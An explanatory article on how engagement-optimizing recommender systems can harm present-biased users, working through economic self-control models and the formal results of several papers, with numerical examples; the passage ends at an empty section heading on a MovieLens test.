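# Engagement optimization against present-biased users in recommender systems

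## What is present bias, and what do recommenders assume about choice?

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos, films or products a person sees, and in what order. Recommenders fill social network feeds and the home pages of video services. Most of them record what people click, watch and share, then rank new items by the predicted chance that each person will respond in these ways. Researchers call this measured behaviour engagement, and they call ranking items to maximize it engagement optimization.

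People often do things in the moment that they had planned not to do and later regret. Economists call one common form of this present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. A recommender that treats every click as a sign of what the person wants will learn these lapses as preferences too. Economists have studied self-control for about seventy years, but most work applying that research to recommenders is from the last few years.

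### From clicks to a ranking

The social network X shows how such a system works in practice, because it released the code of its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026) reported. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from a global pool. A neural network then takes in the user's past engagement together with the candidates and estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists them. Eleven are ways of engaging: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching the video, expanding the photo, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author. The other four (marking the post "not interested", blocking, muting, reporting) register dislike. Finally, according to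 X, the system combines the probabilities into one weighted score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + w₁₅ × P(report)

The weights strongly affect the ranking. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.3, while a post with a 5 percent chance of each scores 0.55 and ranks higher. The sum has no term for whether the user is glad, an hour later, to have seen the post.

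Treating the score as a measure of what users want relies on revealed preference, the economic assumption that people's choices show what they want. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) breaks this assumption into two premises. The first is that each user has a single utility function, which assigns every option a value to that user. The second is that the user always chooses the available option with the highest value. If both premises hold, click logs record what users want, and a platform that raises engagement benefits its users.

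Taking longer sessions as a sign of a happier user is sensible for some people some of the time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that the inference is correct for a user who never acts on impulse. To illustrate how it goes wrong, the paper describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Because the host means well, Kleinberg and his co-authors think the trouble goes deeper than greed for advertising money. A platform that cared only about pleasing its users would make the same mistake if it inferred their wants from their behaviour. It would also be a mistake to stop refilling everything, since the same inference is correct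 for other foods, such as the salad.

### The beta-delta formula

Economists usually model patience with exponential discounting, in which each period of delay multiplies the value of a pleasure or a cost by the same factor, δ (delta), which is at most 1. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that this is the only kind of discounting under which people who keep reconsidering their plans will always confirm them. Someone who discounts this way gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956, so they make the same choice between them. Under any other pattern of discounting, people can break their own plans even when nothing unexpected happens.

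People seem to depart from these assumptions by favoring the present. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an example. In February, virtually everyone would choose seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 over eight hours on April 15, but given the same choice on the morning of April 1, most of us would put the work off.

The standard way to write this down adds a second number, β (beta), to the discounting formula. Total utility as the person sees it at time t is

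U(t) = u(t) + β × [δ u(t+1) + δ² u(t+2) + δ³ u(t+3) + …]

where u(t) is the pleasure or pain felt in period t. Everything later than now gets multiplied once by β, however much later it is. If β equals 1, the formula is plain exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person is present-biased.

Suppose β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and an evening of videos brings a pleasure of 6 that night and a harm of 10 the next day, in tiredness and undone work. A week ahead, both are in the future, so β halves both. The evening is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and the person plans to skip it. When the evening comes, the pleasure is immediate and β halves only the harm, so the evening is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1 and the person watches. The choice reverses even though neither the videos nor what the person knows has changed. With this β, the same reversal happens whenever the pleasure is more than half the later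 harm but less than all of it.

The opposite failure occurs when the effort comes first and the benefit later. A demanding documentary that takes 6 in effort tonight and gives 10 in lasting benefit looks good in advance (0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2) but bad on the night (0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1). In their survey *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) work through the same arithmetic for exercise, which a present-biased person always intends to begin tomorrow. Because of present bias, a platform's records therefore include users' lapses but omit the good intentions they didn't act on.

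Even a little short-term impatience is hard to square with exponential discounting. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded daily, that gives next year a weight of 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026, so he would have to care about 40 times more about now than about a year from now, which nobody does. They also warn that β can be mismeasured. If a month of consumption is the sum of thirty daily decisions, each with a small bias, an economist who models the month as one decision will find far more impatience than the person would show in a single choice between now and next month. Feed users make a new decision every few seconds, so the problem ought to be worse there.

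### Three families of self-control model

The beta-delta formula is one account of why people fail to do what they intended. Anwar and his co-authors sort the economic theories into three families, which differ in where they place the conflict.

Models of **present-biased discounting**, developed by Strotz, Laibson, and O'Donoghue and Rabin, describe a conflict between one person's selves at different times. Today's self wants next week's self to choose sensibly, but next week's self will want something else. What a person does today can therefore depend on what they expect to do later. Fudenberg and Levine (2006) point out in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* that this often leads to several equilibria, so the same person in the same circumstances could settle into a good pattern or a bad one, each sustained by the expectation that it will continue. Their own model has only one equilibrium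 in the cases economists usually study.

Their model belongs to the family of **dual selves**, in which two parts of a person compete at the same moment. Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, treated the individual as an organization, with a far-sighted planner as the employer and a short-sighted doer as staff with their own interests. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted this among the contributions for which Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics. In Fudenberg and Levine's version, a patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves who care only about the present. At each step, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which reduces utility but changes what the short-run self wants. Then the short-run self acts.

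In Fudenberg and Levine's model, self-control takes effort, so anything else that uses up effort should weaken it. People with a lot on their minds should give in to temptation more often, and Fudenberg and Levine cite experiments in which they do. The plain beta-delta formula does not account for this unless β changes with the circumstances. The recommender model of Kleinberg and his co-authors is a starker dual-self model. An impulsive system, which they call system 1, reacts to the item at hand and can carry the user on to the next before the reflective system, system 2, can affect the choice.

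The third family makes **temptation a feature of the menu**. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch and knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. Her preferences stay the same all day. What she cares about, besides what she eats, is which dishes are on offer. Gul and Pesendorfer give each dish x a commitment value u(x), its worth if it were the only choice, and a temptation value v(x). The worth of a menu is

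U(menu) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

so she picks the dish with the highest u + v and then bears a cost equal to the temptation she turned down. Say the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. With both on the menu she still orders the vegetarian dish (10 against 7), but the menu is worth 7, because resisting the hamburger cost her 3. Raise the hamburger's v to 8 and she orders it (12 against 10), and the menu is worth 4, exactly what a hamburger-only restaurant would give her.

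Even when she would resist the hamburger, she would pay to have it taken off the menu. Ericson and Laibson note that present-biased people, by contrast, will pay for a restriction only if it changes what they choose. If users face temptation like hers, a tempting thumbnail could leave them worse off without any click to record the harm. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that only the most tempting option on a menu matters for temptation. They mention that temptation might instead build up as the menu gets longer, but set this possibility aside to keep their theory close to the standard one. That simplification is harmless enough for a lunch menu, but less obviously so for a feed with hundreds of items.

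The three families of models overlap. Bénabou and Pycia showed that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can be rewritten as a struggle between a planner and a doer that uses up resources. When temptation is too strong to resist, as with the hamburger at v = 8, the menu model predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's. Choice data will often fit all three.

### Foreseeing one's own lapses

The effects of present bias depend on whether people know they have it. Economists call people naive if they do not foresee their future lapses of self-control, and sophisticated if they do. In the example above, a naive viewer believes a week ahead that they will not spend the evening watching videos, while a sophisticated viewer knows they will. Most people are probably somewhere in between, aware of their bias but underestimating it. Modellers represent this by assuming that people believe their β is higher than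 it is.

Sophistication helps with unpleasant tasks, because a naive person can put off a chore forever while sincerely believing they will do it tomorrow. With immediate pleasures, it can backfire. Suppose a person with β = 0.5, who values any later reward at half its worth, may have a treat once, on any of three days. The treat is worth 4 on Monday, 6 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday. Someone without present bias waits for the 10. The naive person waits on Monday, because half of 10 is more than 4, and fully expects to hold out until Wednesday. But on Tuesday 6 is more than half of 10, so they take the treat then. The sophisticated person foresees Tuesday's lapse, so on Monday they compare 4 with half of 6 and take the 4. O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 paper shows that giving in early because one expects to lapse later can severely harm sophisticated people even when their present bias is tiny.

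Sophisticated people can also use a commitment device, a restriction they place on their own future choices. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus asking to be tied up, and admitted that he took his own university salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* made the case in 1997 for assets that are slow to sell, because people cannot spend that money immediately. A screen-time limit on a phone is also a commitment device. The sophisticated viewer with β = 0.5 would give up as much as 2 units of utility today to block next week's evening of videos, while the fully naive viewer would give up nothing because they see no need for the block.

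O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) advise against treating every such restriction as a sign of present bias. Shoppers who keep buying small packets of snacks, when a large one would be cheaper, may be trying to limit how much they eat, or they may keep wrongly predicting that they won't be hungry. Nor does the absence of restrictions show that someone has no present bias, because people with real self-control problems may refuse to restrict their own choices. Strotz attributed this to uncertainty, since people also value being able to change their minds and will pay for that too.

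### Whose judgement counts

Calling a lapse a harm requires a standard of what is good for the user, and recommender models use the reflective system's judgement. Kleinberg and his co-authors treat its preferences as the user's "actual" ones and the impulsive system as an obstacle to them. Anwar and his co-authors separate an item's enrichment, its inherent value to the user, from its temptation, its immediate pull on the user's choice, and they define enrichment as whatever the user genuinely wants to optimize. For the beta-delta model, O'Donoghue and Rabin defend an equivalent standard, long-run utility, which sets β to 1. The evening of videos then counts as 6 − 10 = −4, however it seemed to the user at the time.

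The main objection is that the impulsive self's enjoyment is also the user's, and it isn't obvious why the person who regrets the videos the next morning should decide whether they were worth watching. Strotz thought an individual over time was "an infinity of individuals", so that ranking their wishes was as hard as ranking the wishes of different people. Ericson and Laibson say "present-focused" instead of "present-biased" because "bias" already assumes a mistake. The objection is stronger against some models than others. Long-run utility counts the pleasure of 6 in full and removes only the extra weight it got from being immediate. In the model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, the impulsive system's utility determines whether the user carries on but is left out of welfare, so a pleasure counts only if the reflective system values it. Modellers reply that the long-run view is what fully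 informed people would want for their own future behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin add that the main rival standard, which asks whether a change is better from the person's point of view at every time, often gives the same verdict. Even Strotz, who thought the ethical question might be unanswerable, was willing to trust people's judgement about any stretch of their lives that did not begin right away. He worried about decisions that bring pleasure now and harm later, and an evening in front of a feed can contain several hundred of them.

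## How can more engagement leave a user worse off?

Kleinberg and colleagues built a small mathematical model of a platform that wants its users to benefit from a feed of posts or videos but can measure only how long they stay. The platform is like a host who keeps refilling the chip bowl, mistaking an empty bowl for a sign that the guests are happy. Under some conditions, maximizing time spent benefits users, but under others, time spent keeps rising until users get nothing out of the platform.

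### The two phases of a session

The user goes through the feed one item at a time. While the user still wants to be there, each item is worth v on average to the reflective system. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, and the value of that time, W, is the user's outside option. If v is below W, the feed isn't worth opening.

Users also reach a point where they have had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective system still gets value from further items. Otherwise, every later item in that session is worth nothing to it. Kleinberg and his co-authors call q the span of the content. A weather forecast has a span close to zero, because one is enough.

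After each item, whether or not the user has had enough, the impulsive system moves them on to the next with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. The reflective system only decides whether to stay when an item fails to trigger the impulsive system.

A session therefore has a wanted phase and, after it, an overrun. In the wanted phase the user is glad to continue, so it makes no difference which system is in control. This phase always contains one item, contains a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each brings a net gain of v − W. In the overrun, the reflective system wants to leave but has to wait until the impulsive system lets go. The last wanted item leads to one unwanted item with probability p, to two with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). Each of these costs the user W and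 gives nothing back. Adding the phases gives the expected session length, E[T], and the user's expected utility, E[S]:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective system can't control the overrun, but it can anticipate it. If E[S] is negative, the user doesn't open the app, so session length and utility are both zero.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let the moreishness of the feed vary.

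| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Two wanted items at 3 each give the user a total value of 6, whatever p is. Every item, wanted or not, takes time worth 1 to the user. Utility is therefore 6 minus the length of the session, so each extra item lowers it by 1. Session length triples between the first row and the fourth, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard that tracks it.

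### Why the longest sessions are worth nothing

Suppose the platform can change only p, and experiments until it finds the value with the longest sessions. As long as utility is above zero, the user has something to gain from visiting and will put up with a slightly more moreish feed. The platform can then raise p a little and get a longer session. This stops working only when the user has nothing left to gain, so the feed that maximizes engagement is the one with E[S] = 0. That is Proposition 3.1 in the paper. Solving for p gives

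p = 1 − W / [(v − W)/(1 − q) + W]

which is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 in the example.

A utility of zero means that, on average, the user does no better than by staying away. At p = 0.8, about 38 percent of sessions leave the user worse off than not visiting, compared with about 7 percent at p = 0.5. The user keeps coming because the other sessions make up for the bad ones. So, at least in this model, a user can regret many visits and still be right to make them.

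Above 0.8 the user quits, without any warning in the session data. The model has no memory, so a user who still wants more after the fifth item faces the same odds as a user about to open the app. If staying isn't worthwhile, neither is opening the app, and the user never starts. Sessions therefore keep getting longer as the user becomes dissatisfied, until at 0.8 the average falls from six items to none. Kleinberg and his co-authors connect this to people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users. The model explains a pattern that people recognize, but the paper offers no data on how common such exits are.

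The result of zero utility also depends on how moreish the platform can make its content. If the most moreish content available had p = 0.5, the longest sessions would still leave the user with a utility of 3 out of a possible 4. The result is worrying for online platforms because they choose from an enormous supply of content and can tune their choice very finely. The paper compares this to a host who could bioengineer the chips.

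### Good intentions don't help

A longer session can leave a user better or worse off. In the feed with p = 0.5, sessions last three items on average and the user's utility is 3. Raising the span q from 0.5 to 0.75 lengthens the average session to five items and raises utility to 7. Raising the moreishness p from 0.5 to 0.75 while leaving q at 0.5 also lengthens the average session to five items, but cuts utility to 1. An A/B test, which shows two versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, would find the same gain in session length for both changes.

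The same goes for anyone else who has only users' behaviour to work from. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a browser plugin that re-ranks a feed on the user's behalf. It has no advertisers, but without further information it would also put the most engaging items at the top.

Kinder managers or a switch from advertising to subscriptions would therefore not fix the problem unless the platform also learned something about p, q and v. Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest several ways to do this, including surveying users after a session.

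### The content manifold

A platform controls p, q and v only indirectly, through features of its content such as topic, length or how many posts come from friends. Each choice of features produces some combination of moreishness, span and value that the platform never observes. Kleinberg and his co-authors call the set of combinations available to a platform its content manifold. Unlike a manifold in mathematics, it doesn't have to be a smooth curve or surface, and can be nearly any set of points in the three-dimensional space of p, q and v. As the platform experiments with features, it moves around on this set but sees only whether sessions get longer or shorter.

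Three examples in the paper show how much depends on the shape of the set. All three can start from the feed with p = 0, q = 0.5 and v = 3, where the session lasts two items and utility is 4.

- **Rising quality.** The platform finds content with a longer span and a higher value, and moreishness stays at zero. With q = 0.6 and v = 3.1, the session grows to 2.5 items and utility to 5.25. The two always rise together, so the platform that maximizes engagement has also done the best it can for the user.
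- **Rising moreishness.** Only p changes, as in the table above. Engagement and utility move in opposite directions from the beginning.
- **Both together.** Content that appeals to impulse is often also more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose v rises along with p, so that v = 3 + p. Utility then climbs at first, to a peak of 4.17 at p = 0.29, where a session lasts 2.4 items. Beyond that it declines, and it reaches zero at p = 0.85, where a session lasts 7.7 items. The platform passes the best feed for its users early on and has no reason to stop there.

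The third example works this way only if value rises fast enough to make up for the overrun. For utility to grow at all, v has to increase by more than W(1 − q), here 0.5, for each unit of p. If v rises more slowly than that, any moreishness harms the user. If it rises much faster, the best feed for the user can be very moreish. With v = 3 + 4p, for example, utility peaks at p = 0.65, so a rule against moreish content would make that user worse off.

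Platforms can also change p, q and v by mixing sources. If a feed draws each item at random from several sources, such as sports highlights and science videos, its p, q and v are weighted averages of the sources' values, but the user's utility is not. For example, if two sources both have q = 0.5 and v = 3, but one has p = 0 and the other has p = 0.8, they give utilities of 4 and 0 on their own, which average 2. An equal mixture has p = 0.4 and gives a utility of 3.33, because the less moreish items break up runs of unwanted viewing before they get long. The paper treats a suggested break in a feed as an item of this kind.

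### Two ways to part

Theorem 4.1 covers every content manifold, not just the tidy ones in the examples. Compare the content that is best for the user with the content that gets the most engagement, and suppose that they differ, with each strictly better on its own measure. Then at least one of two things must be true of the content that gets the most engagement:

1. It has higher moreishness.
2. It has a longer span and a lower value.

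To prove this, suppose the engaging content is no more moreish than the best content. Then its overrun is at most as long, so its longer sessions must come from a longer wanted phase, which means a higher q. The user consumes more wanted items and no more unwanted ones but still ends up with less utility, so each wanted item must be worth less.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the second case with a user looking for a tutorial video. One clear video solves the problem, while a series of confusing ones also solves it but takes longer. For example, suppose W = 1 and neither option has any moreishness. The clear tutorial has v = 6 and q = 0, so the session lasts one item and utility is 5. The confusing videos have v = 2 and q = 0.75, so the session lasts four items on average and utility is 4. A platform that maximizes engagement will serve the confusing series, which is four times as engaging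 but worse for the user.

Nobody in this example acts on impulse, so it narrows the paper's claim that longer sessions mean happier users when the impulsive system plays no part. The claim holds when content differs only in span, but once value varies too, engagement optimization can hurt even a user with perfect self-control. The result is worse still for such users in *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022), where a fully rational user wants information to make a decision and a platform chooses what information to send to hold the user's attention as long as possible. The platform's best strategy leaves the user no better off than deciding without any information.

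Hébert and Zhong give the example of a user who must pick one of two actions, gains 1 if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and loses 2 for each unit of time spent waiting. A user who could design the information would expect a net gain of about 0.24. The platform can get more engagement by sending rarer but more decisive signals. In one version, the user waits more than three times as long on average and expects a net gain of about 0.02, just enough to make waiting worthwhile. Making the signals even rarer reduces this gain to zero. Unlike the well-meaning platform of Kleinberg and his co-authors, this one is not benevolent and knows exactly what the user wants. In both models, the user's only protection is the option to leave, and the platform is free to push right up to that limit. When Hébert and Zhong restrict the signals that the platform can send, the user may keep some of the benefit.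 Someone who spends hours on a platform and gains nothing overall is therefore not necessarily impulsive.

### When engagement is a safe guide

Some content is more like salad, and for that Theorem 4.2 gives a guarantee. It has two conditions: no content on the manifold is very moreish, and all content has roughly the same value. Let m be the highest moreishness anywhere on the manifold, and suppose every item's value lies within b of some typical value v₀. Let T* be the session length under the content that is best for the user. Then a platform that maximizes engagement costs the user at most

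2b × T* + m(v₀ + b)/(1 − m)

compared with the best it could have done. The first term allows for the platform choosing content that is worth slightly less per item. The second allows for the overrun, which can last at most m/(1 − m) items on average. Each of those items counts at the full v₀ + b and not just at W, because the platform may have replaced a wanted item with an unwanted one, and the user then loses the value of the wanted item as well as the time.

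When v₀ = 3, m = 0.1, b = 0.1 and the best feed gives two items and a utility of 4, the user loses at most 0.74 and so keeps more than 80 percent of the possible utility. If m is 0.5 instead, the loss could be as much as 3.5, so the user is guaranteed a utility of only 0.5.

Both conditions concern quantities that the platform can't observe, so designers can use the theorem to decide what to check but not to confirm that a given feed is safe. The theorem also gives some support to ordinary practice, because plenty of services probably meet the conditions. A library of recorded lectures of similar quality, with no autoplay, seems a fair candidate, while a general-purpose social feed is much less likely to qualify because it mixes very different kinds of content.

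### Which results depend on the assumptions

The reflective system in this model is fully sophisticated, so it correctly estimates what a visit will be worth on average. Evidence suggests that real users are nearly, but not fully, sophisticated. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recorded the smartphone use of about 2,000 American adults and asked them to predict how much time they would spend on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The control group repeatedly underestimated their use, by 6.1 minutes a day or about 4 percent, even after being reminded of their recent use.

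An error of that size changes the example only slightly. If users expect sessions of six items and actually stay for 6.25, the worst feed they will tolerate leaves them with a utility of −0.25 per visit instead of zero. Larger errors matter much more. Entirely naive users expect no overrun, so they keep coming back however moreish the feed becomes, with no sudden exit and no floor of zero on their utility. At p = 0.9, their sessions last eleven items and their utility is −5. The experiment's 4 percent also covers only errors in predicting minutes, which is easier than predicting whether the minutes will be worth it. The floor of zero is therefore best read as applying only to users who understand themselves well.

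The model leaves out habits. Past use doesn't change its users' preferences or make quitting harder. Allcott and colleagues found that social media use is habit-forming and that habit amplifies the effect of self-control problems. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and note that in models of addiction, past consumption usually affects how people feel when they stop as well as when they continue. Suppose heavy use has made life off the platform duller, so that W feels like 0.8 instead of 1. The user in the example will now tolerate a moreishness of up to about 0.85. At that level, each visit is worth −1.5 measured against the original W. A user with a habit can therefore be right to stay today and still be worse off than if they had never started.

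The single cliff is the most fragile result, because it assumes that a user either wants more or is completely done. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues instead model a user who tires steadily, so that each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose that fraction is 0.8, with v = 3 and W = 1 as before. As p rises, sessions lengthen except at roughly 0.53, 0.73, 0.82 and 0.88, where the user decides to give up earlier and sessions drop by one item. At about 0.91, users leave altogether, and the average session falls from eleven items to none. They still leave suddenly and with a utility of zero, but the four earlier drops could warn a platform that was watching for them.

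*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models departures in another way. Satisfaction builds up over all of a user's past experiences, the chance of continuing rises with it, and people who leave may come back, though with a lower probability. If the chance of continuing rises smoothly, a feed that gets worse loses its users gradually. Differences between users would also make departures more gradual, since people with better things to do would quit earlier.

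Finally, the formulas assume that every item is drawn independently from the same distribution and that the feed doesn't adapt to what the user does. The authors defend this for sessions that are short compared with the supply of suitable content. But recommenders put the items they expect to be most engaging first, so moreishness may fall as the user scrolls. If it started at 0.8 and dropped by 0.2 with each unwanted item, the average overrun would be 1.5 items instead of 4. A feed that learns during the session what keeps the user scrolling could instead make moreishness rise. Either way, the exact numbers would change, but engagement and utility should still diverge in the same two ways, because a feed can hook people or make them take longer to find what they came for even when its items differ.

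Users of an adaptive feed can also influence what it shows them, instead of just leaving. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), the algorithm updates its guess about the user after every recommendation, and the user's reflective system can turn down an item to influence what comes next. Users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while the algorithm steers the rest. In the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, users can only stay or leave, and they never have to choose between a good item and a tempting one.

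## What should be recommended when tempting items crowd out better ones?

On a home page, users choose between items, and the most tempting item is often not the best one. Anwar and colleagues model this choice. Each item has an enrichment u and a temptation v. (In the session model, v stood for an item's value.) The user gives every available option a choice score,

score = λ × u + (1 − λ) × v

and takes the option with the highest score. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means that impulse dominates. In each round, the user also has one outside option, something to do off the platform, with its own enrichment and temptation. The recommender's goal is to maximize the user's total enrichment, including enrichment from time spent elsewhere.

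Suppose λ is 0.25 and the platform has three videos.

| Option | Enrichment u | Temptation v | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B, a gossip clip | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| C, a popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Outside option, a phone game | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the platform recommends only A, the most enriching video, the user plays the game instead and gets a value of 1. Recommending only B, the most clickable, gives the user 3. Recommending only C gives 5, because C is just tempting enough that the user chooses it over the game. Ranking purely by quality does worst here because it selects A.

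### Why an extra recommendation can do harm

If B is added to the page next to C, the user picks B and the yield drops from 5 to 3. This can't happen in a standard model, where users always choose what is best for them and lose at most the time spent looking at an extra item. In this model the harm has no limit. A video with an enrichment of −20 and a temptation of 14 would score 5.5, so the user would choose it over C.

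In the enrichment-temptation model, an extra item harms the user only if they choose it. An item with u = 0 and v = 5.5 would score 4.125, just below C, so it would do no harm. In Gul and Pesendorfer's menu model, the user would be worse off even if they resisted that item. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested for this effect in a laboratory, where the temptation was to read a story during a tedious task. A quarter to a third of the participants preferred a menu without the story even though they expected to resist it. For them, the enrichment-temptation model understates the harm of a page crowded with tempting items.

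### The greedy rule

Real platforms don't know what each user would otherwise be doing at a given moment, so Anwar and his co-authors' main theorem assumes a platform that knows everything except which outside option is available in the current round. The best strategy for this platform is "locally greedy", meaning that in each round it shows the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone, counting the enrichment of the outside option whenever the user prefers it.

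For example, suppose that on some evenings a novel replaces the game as the outside option. The novel has u = 6 and v = 2, so it scores 3, and the user would choose the lecture over it. If the novel is the outside option with probability r, recommending the lecture (A) yields 1 + 7r on average, while recommending C still yields 5. The lecture is the better recommendation when r is above 4/7, about 57 percent.

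The platform can ignore the future in this model, which is a little surprising because users never watch the same video twice, so showing a good one now uses it up. The proof is a swapping argument that compares the greedy strategy with one that opens with a different item and is greedy afterwards. If the greedy order would have reached that item before the rounds ran out, moving it to its place in that order leaves the expected total unchanged. Otherwise, the platform does at least as well by giving that round to an item from the greedy order.

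The argument assumes that each round's outside option comes from the same distribution, whatever happened before, and that users' tastes stay fixed, so it leaves out fatigue and habit. It also implies, oddly, that a video the user turns down remains the best one to show, so the platform shows it again in the next round.

### What the user would do instead

The right recommendation depends heavily on the outside option. Suppose its choice score varies from round to round, following a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The user then picks A over it 31 percent of the time, C 60 percent and B 98 percent. Write P for this probability and E for the average enrichment of the outside options. The expected yield of recommending an item is

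P × u + (1 − P) × E

and the best choice changes with E.

| Average enrichment off the platform, E | Yield of A | Yield of B | Yield of C | Best to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 | B |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | C |
| 4 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | A |

If a user's alternative to watching is harmful, the most tempting video is the best one to recommend because it keeps them from that alternative. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a user who would otherwise be gambling online. An informational video about language models won't hold this user's attention, but an episode of *MythBusters* might. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the informational video is the better recommendation because the student will probably turn it down and go back to work.

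Users click the same way in every row of the table, so a platform cannot tell from click data which row applies. A platform that treats every departure as a loss in effect assumes the top row.

Engagement research usually leaves this question open. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of about two million American Netflix subscribers. The model implies that recommending titles by general popularity would cut engagement by 12 percent. It sets the baseline utility of the outside option, watching nothing on Netflix that day, to zero. This convention is harmless for predicting choices, but it gives no information about how good the evenings away from Netflix were, so Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' welfare.

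Some designs do compare a recommendation with the alternatives. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that an app suggesting outings should make no suggestion unless it is close enough to the best activity available to the user. They test the rule on simulated travellers. For tempted users, though, the best available activity is the wrong comparison. In the three-video example, C falls 3 short of A, so a recommender that tolerated a shortfall of at most 2 would reject C and suggest A, and the user would play the game instead.

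### Separating enrichment from temptation

A platform can't observe u or v directly, and it can't separate them using clicks alone, since B could be popular because of either one. Anwar and his co-authors propose using ratings as well. They assume that a rating depends on the same two quantities as a choice, but that enrichment counts at least as much in a rating as in a choice, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

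If the two weights differ, ratings and choices give two equations in two unknowns. Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.75 in a user's ratings and 0.25 in their choices. Video A then has a rating score of 6.5 and a choice score of 3.5, and the only solution is u = 8 and v = 2. If the weights were equal, the two equations would be identical and the method would fail.

In practice, the platform has to estimate the weights as well. The method describes each user and each item by a few numbers, which combine to give the item's enrichment and temptation for that user. It then fits these numbers and the weights to the recorded ratings and choices. For outside options, it estimates the distribution of choice scores from how often users leave. It takes the average enrichment of these options from a source other than the logs, such as a short survey, and assumes that an option's enrichment is unrelated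 to its choice score. That assumption is doubtful for someone whose strongest outside temptation is gambling.

The method is sensitive to errors in the weights. If users' ratings put a weight of only 0.5 on enrichment but the platform assumes 0.75, it would estimate B's enrichment at 4.5 instead of 3 and C's at about 4.6 instead of 5. C's lead over B would shrink from 2 to about 0.1, and a little noise could reverse it. The method also has the least evidence on the items it could help most, because users rate only what they consume and an enriching video that nobody finds tempting collects few ratings.

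### The simulations

Anwar and colleagues tested the strategy on 1,000 simulated users, with 250 items on the platform and 100 outside options. Enrichment had a weight of about 0.25 in users' choices and about 0.75 in their ratings. For the first 25 rounds, every user saw 15 random items per round. For the next 50, one of five algorithms chose the 15 items: the proposed strategy, or a ranking by enrichment, temptation, predicted ratings, or predicted clicks. The researchers ran each comparison five times, both with perfect information and with only the estimates described above.

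The proposed strategy gave users the most enrichment in every scenario. The order of the other algorithms depended on users' alternatives to the platform. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, the click and temptation rankings beat the rating and enrichment rankings because they kept users from going elsewhere. When the platform was more tempting than the alternatives, the click and rating rankings mainly lowered users' enrichment by drawing them away from better things to do.

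The simulated users behave exactly as the model assumes, so the strategy's success with perfect information nearly restates the theorem. Its success with estimates is more informative because it shows that the method can recover enough about enrichment and temptation to be useful, at least when ratings and choices differ as much as they do here. The simulations don't establish whether real people's ratings and choices differ that much, or at all.

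The 15-item pages also don't fit the theory well. The user takes the item with the highest choice score, so showing a page has the same effect as showing that item alone. Ranking the three videos by what each yields alone, with the game as the alternative, puts C first and B second. But on a page with both, the user takes B, so the page yields 3, while C alone yields 5. A page built to avoid this problem might do better than the simulated one did.

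### The MovieLens test

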